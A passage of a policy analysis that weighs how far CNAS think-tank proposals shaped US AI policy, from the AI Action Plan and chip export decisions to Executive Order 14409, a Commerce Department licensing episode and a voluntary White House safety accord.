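These matches are weaker evidence of CNAS's influence than they look. More than 10,000 people and organisations responded to the consultation, according to CSET, and the plan reflects many of their recommendations. One respondent, IFP, also asked for government evaluations, research on reliability and better enforcement of export controls. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the plan's main drafter was Dean Ball of the White House science office, rather than a CNAS author.

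The location checks show how hard it is to assign credit, because the same few people were advising several institutions and any division among those institutions would be arbitrary. Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says that he and a colleague wrote the first full report on the idea in 2024. But Aarne was also the first author of CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, published that January. Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that the plan "aligns closely with our bipartisan Chip Security Act", which he had helped to introduce in Congress two months earlier (TimesLIVE, 2025).

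Two of CNAS's requests were unusual enough to be a better test of its influence. It asked for a President's Council on AI, modelled on an earlier council on bioethics, and a system to quickly remove censorship from Chinese open-source models. The plan adopted neither, though it had CAISI study Chinese models. CNAS may still have strengthened the case for the popular ideas, but nothing in the plan points to CNAS in particular.

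Parts of the plan also lacked the means to carry them out. Trump signed three executive orders with it, on permits for data centres, technology exports and "woke" AI, but IAPS noted that none covered the plan's security measures. The plan mentions CAISI 17 times, yet a year later, by CNAS's figures, CAISI still had only about a sixth of the budget that Egan and her co-authors proposed. Egan and colleagues called the plan an ambitious foundation but also a "high-level blueprint" that left questions about legal authority open.

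### Where the government went the other way

The government most clearly rejected CNAS's advice on chips. CNAS authors opposed large sales of advanced chips to China, and James Sanders told The Dispatch that the planned sales would pose a substantial threat to national security, according to CNAS. The administration allowed the H200 sales anyway. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had argued that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them, because selling would give up some of the US lead for little benefit. By November 2026 the government had also restricted large-scale rentals, so its policy was nearly the reverse of their proposal.

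The US government has not adopted licensing for frontier models. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 to address the models' cybersecurity risks. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release. This resembles the phased releases Caleb Withers suggested nine months earlier. But the access is voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Trump expressly said he did not intend to create mandatory licensing.

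Technology companies had a more visible effect on the order than any think tank. Trump postponed the signing in May, reportedly after several prominent executives objected, and then signed a narrower version (SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Earlier drafts had set the early-access period at 90 days (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

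Ten days after he signed it, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nonetheless told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the order to a reported method of getting around the models' safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had found and Amazon's chief executive took to the Treasury secretary. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

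Although this was called a licence, it had little in common with the system that CNAS authors had described in 2023, which called for published standards, tests and outside experts. Commerce instead used export law, and lawyers dispute whether that law covers a foreigner who uses a model on an American server. Rasser, who once directed CNAS's technology programme, wants Congress to create an agency for AI security reviews, with powers short of a shutdown. The administration showed no sign of having the kind of emergency plan that Egan and her co-authors had proposed seven months earlier.

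### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

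Two months before the accord, Ruby Scanlon and Egan had asked for measures on alignment, outside assessment and monitoring, and the accord covers all three in some form. But the companies and the president had stronger reasons to act than a think tank's article. Leading developers had called for a slower pace since the Hugging Face breach, and Trump saw the accord as an alternative to federal legislation, which he opposed.

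He also left out the parts of the CNAS advice that would bind the companies. The announced terms do not require them to report incidents to the government. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require this, but its sponsor introduced it a month before Scanlon and Egan endorsed it, so their article cannot have inspired it.

On 3 December the White House set deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. A company could meet every deadline with a weak standard and a friendly auditor. How much the deadlines achieve depends largely on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings.

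### One recommendation at a time

| Recommendation by CNAS authors | What the government did | Evidence of CNAS influence |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer policy on autonomous weapons | Revised the directive in 2023 | Strong for Horowitz's role, weak for specific proposals |
| A code of conduct for military AI | Launched the Political Declaration in 2023 | Weaker: similar text, and Horowitz was in office |
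| Human control of nuclear launches | Agreed a statement with China in 2024 | Weaker: text matches, but the idea had other backers |
| A compute threshold for frontier models | Required reports in 2023, dropped the rule in 2025 | Weaker: text and timing match, but companies helped to propose it |
| Licences and a new regulator | Refused both | None |
| Location checks on chips | Promised to explore them in 2025; a bill is pending | Shared with IAPS |
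| A central role for CAISI in testing | Gave it many tasks in 2025 | Unproven: many groups asked |
| About $59 million a year for CAISI | Left it at about $10 million as of July 2026 | None |
| Research on reliable AI | Planned a DARPA programme | Unproven: many groups asked |
| Shared simulators for military AI | Planned a virtual proving ground | Weaker: text and timing match |
| Tight limits on chip sales to China | Allowed H200 sales in 2026 | None: officials chose the opposite |
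| Phased release, so that defenders go first | Encouraged 30 days of early access | Weaker: text and timing match |
| Mandatory incident reports | Nothing yet; a bill is pending | None: the bill came before the CNAS article |
| Outside checks on companies' models | Agreed a voluntary accord | Unproven: the Hugging Face incident is a better explanation |

The US government has taken up CNAS authors' proposals most often when they asked officials for a statement, a study or a voluntary scheme, and least often when they would have cost the Treasury money, cost companies sales or delayed a new model.

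### Expert advice or a revolving door?

On a favourable view, this is how expert advice should work. Few officials have time to design a threshold or a budget for a testing office, so they need people who have already done it. It may take years for an event to make an idea urgent, and it helps if someone has worked out the details by then. On this view, it matters little that several groups asked for the same thing, because independent experts are more convincing when they agree.

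Critics say that a small circle of people rotates among government, think tanks and consultancies, and that their advice serves donors or repeats what Washington already believes. The claim that the advice serves donors fits CNAS's record on AI poorly. The Semiconductor Industry Association has donated to CNAS but objected to the Chip Security Act, which is based on ideas that CNAS authors had promoted. CNAS's largest identifiable funder for AI work is a philanthropy concerned about extreme risks, and the government rejected the strictest measures against those risks. Donors may still affect which subjects CNAS studies.

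The charge that CNAS follows an existing consensus is more convincing. In July 2023 Michael Depp and Withers, with Tim Fist, asked Congress for a regulator that could enforce minimum standards on frontier AI. In March 2025 Depp and Withers, with other co-authors, asked the Trump administration for "an agile, pro-innovation approach to AI risk management" and wrote of securing America's "AI dominance". By then models were more capable and there was a new president. Depp and Withers may have sincerely revised their views, or decided that modest advice was more likely to be adopted, but in either case some of the influence ran from the government to CNAS.

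CNAS authors have sometimes gone further than federal policy, however. Scanlon and Egan called for mandatory incident reports when federal policy left reporting voluntary, as it still does. Congress may be more receptive to such proposals after Democrats take control in January 2027, and Richard Fontaine has already published a ten-item national security agenda for the new Congress through CNAS.
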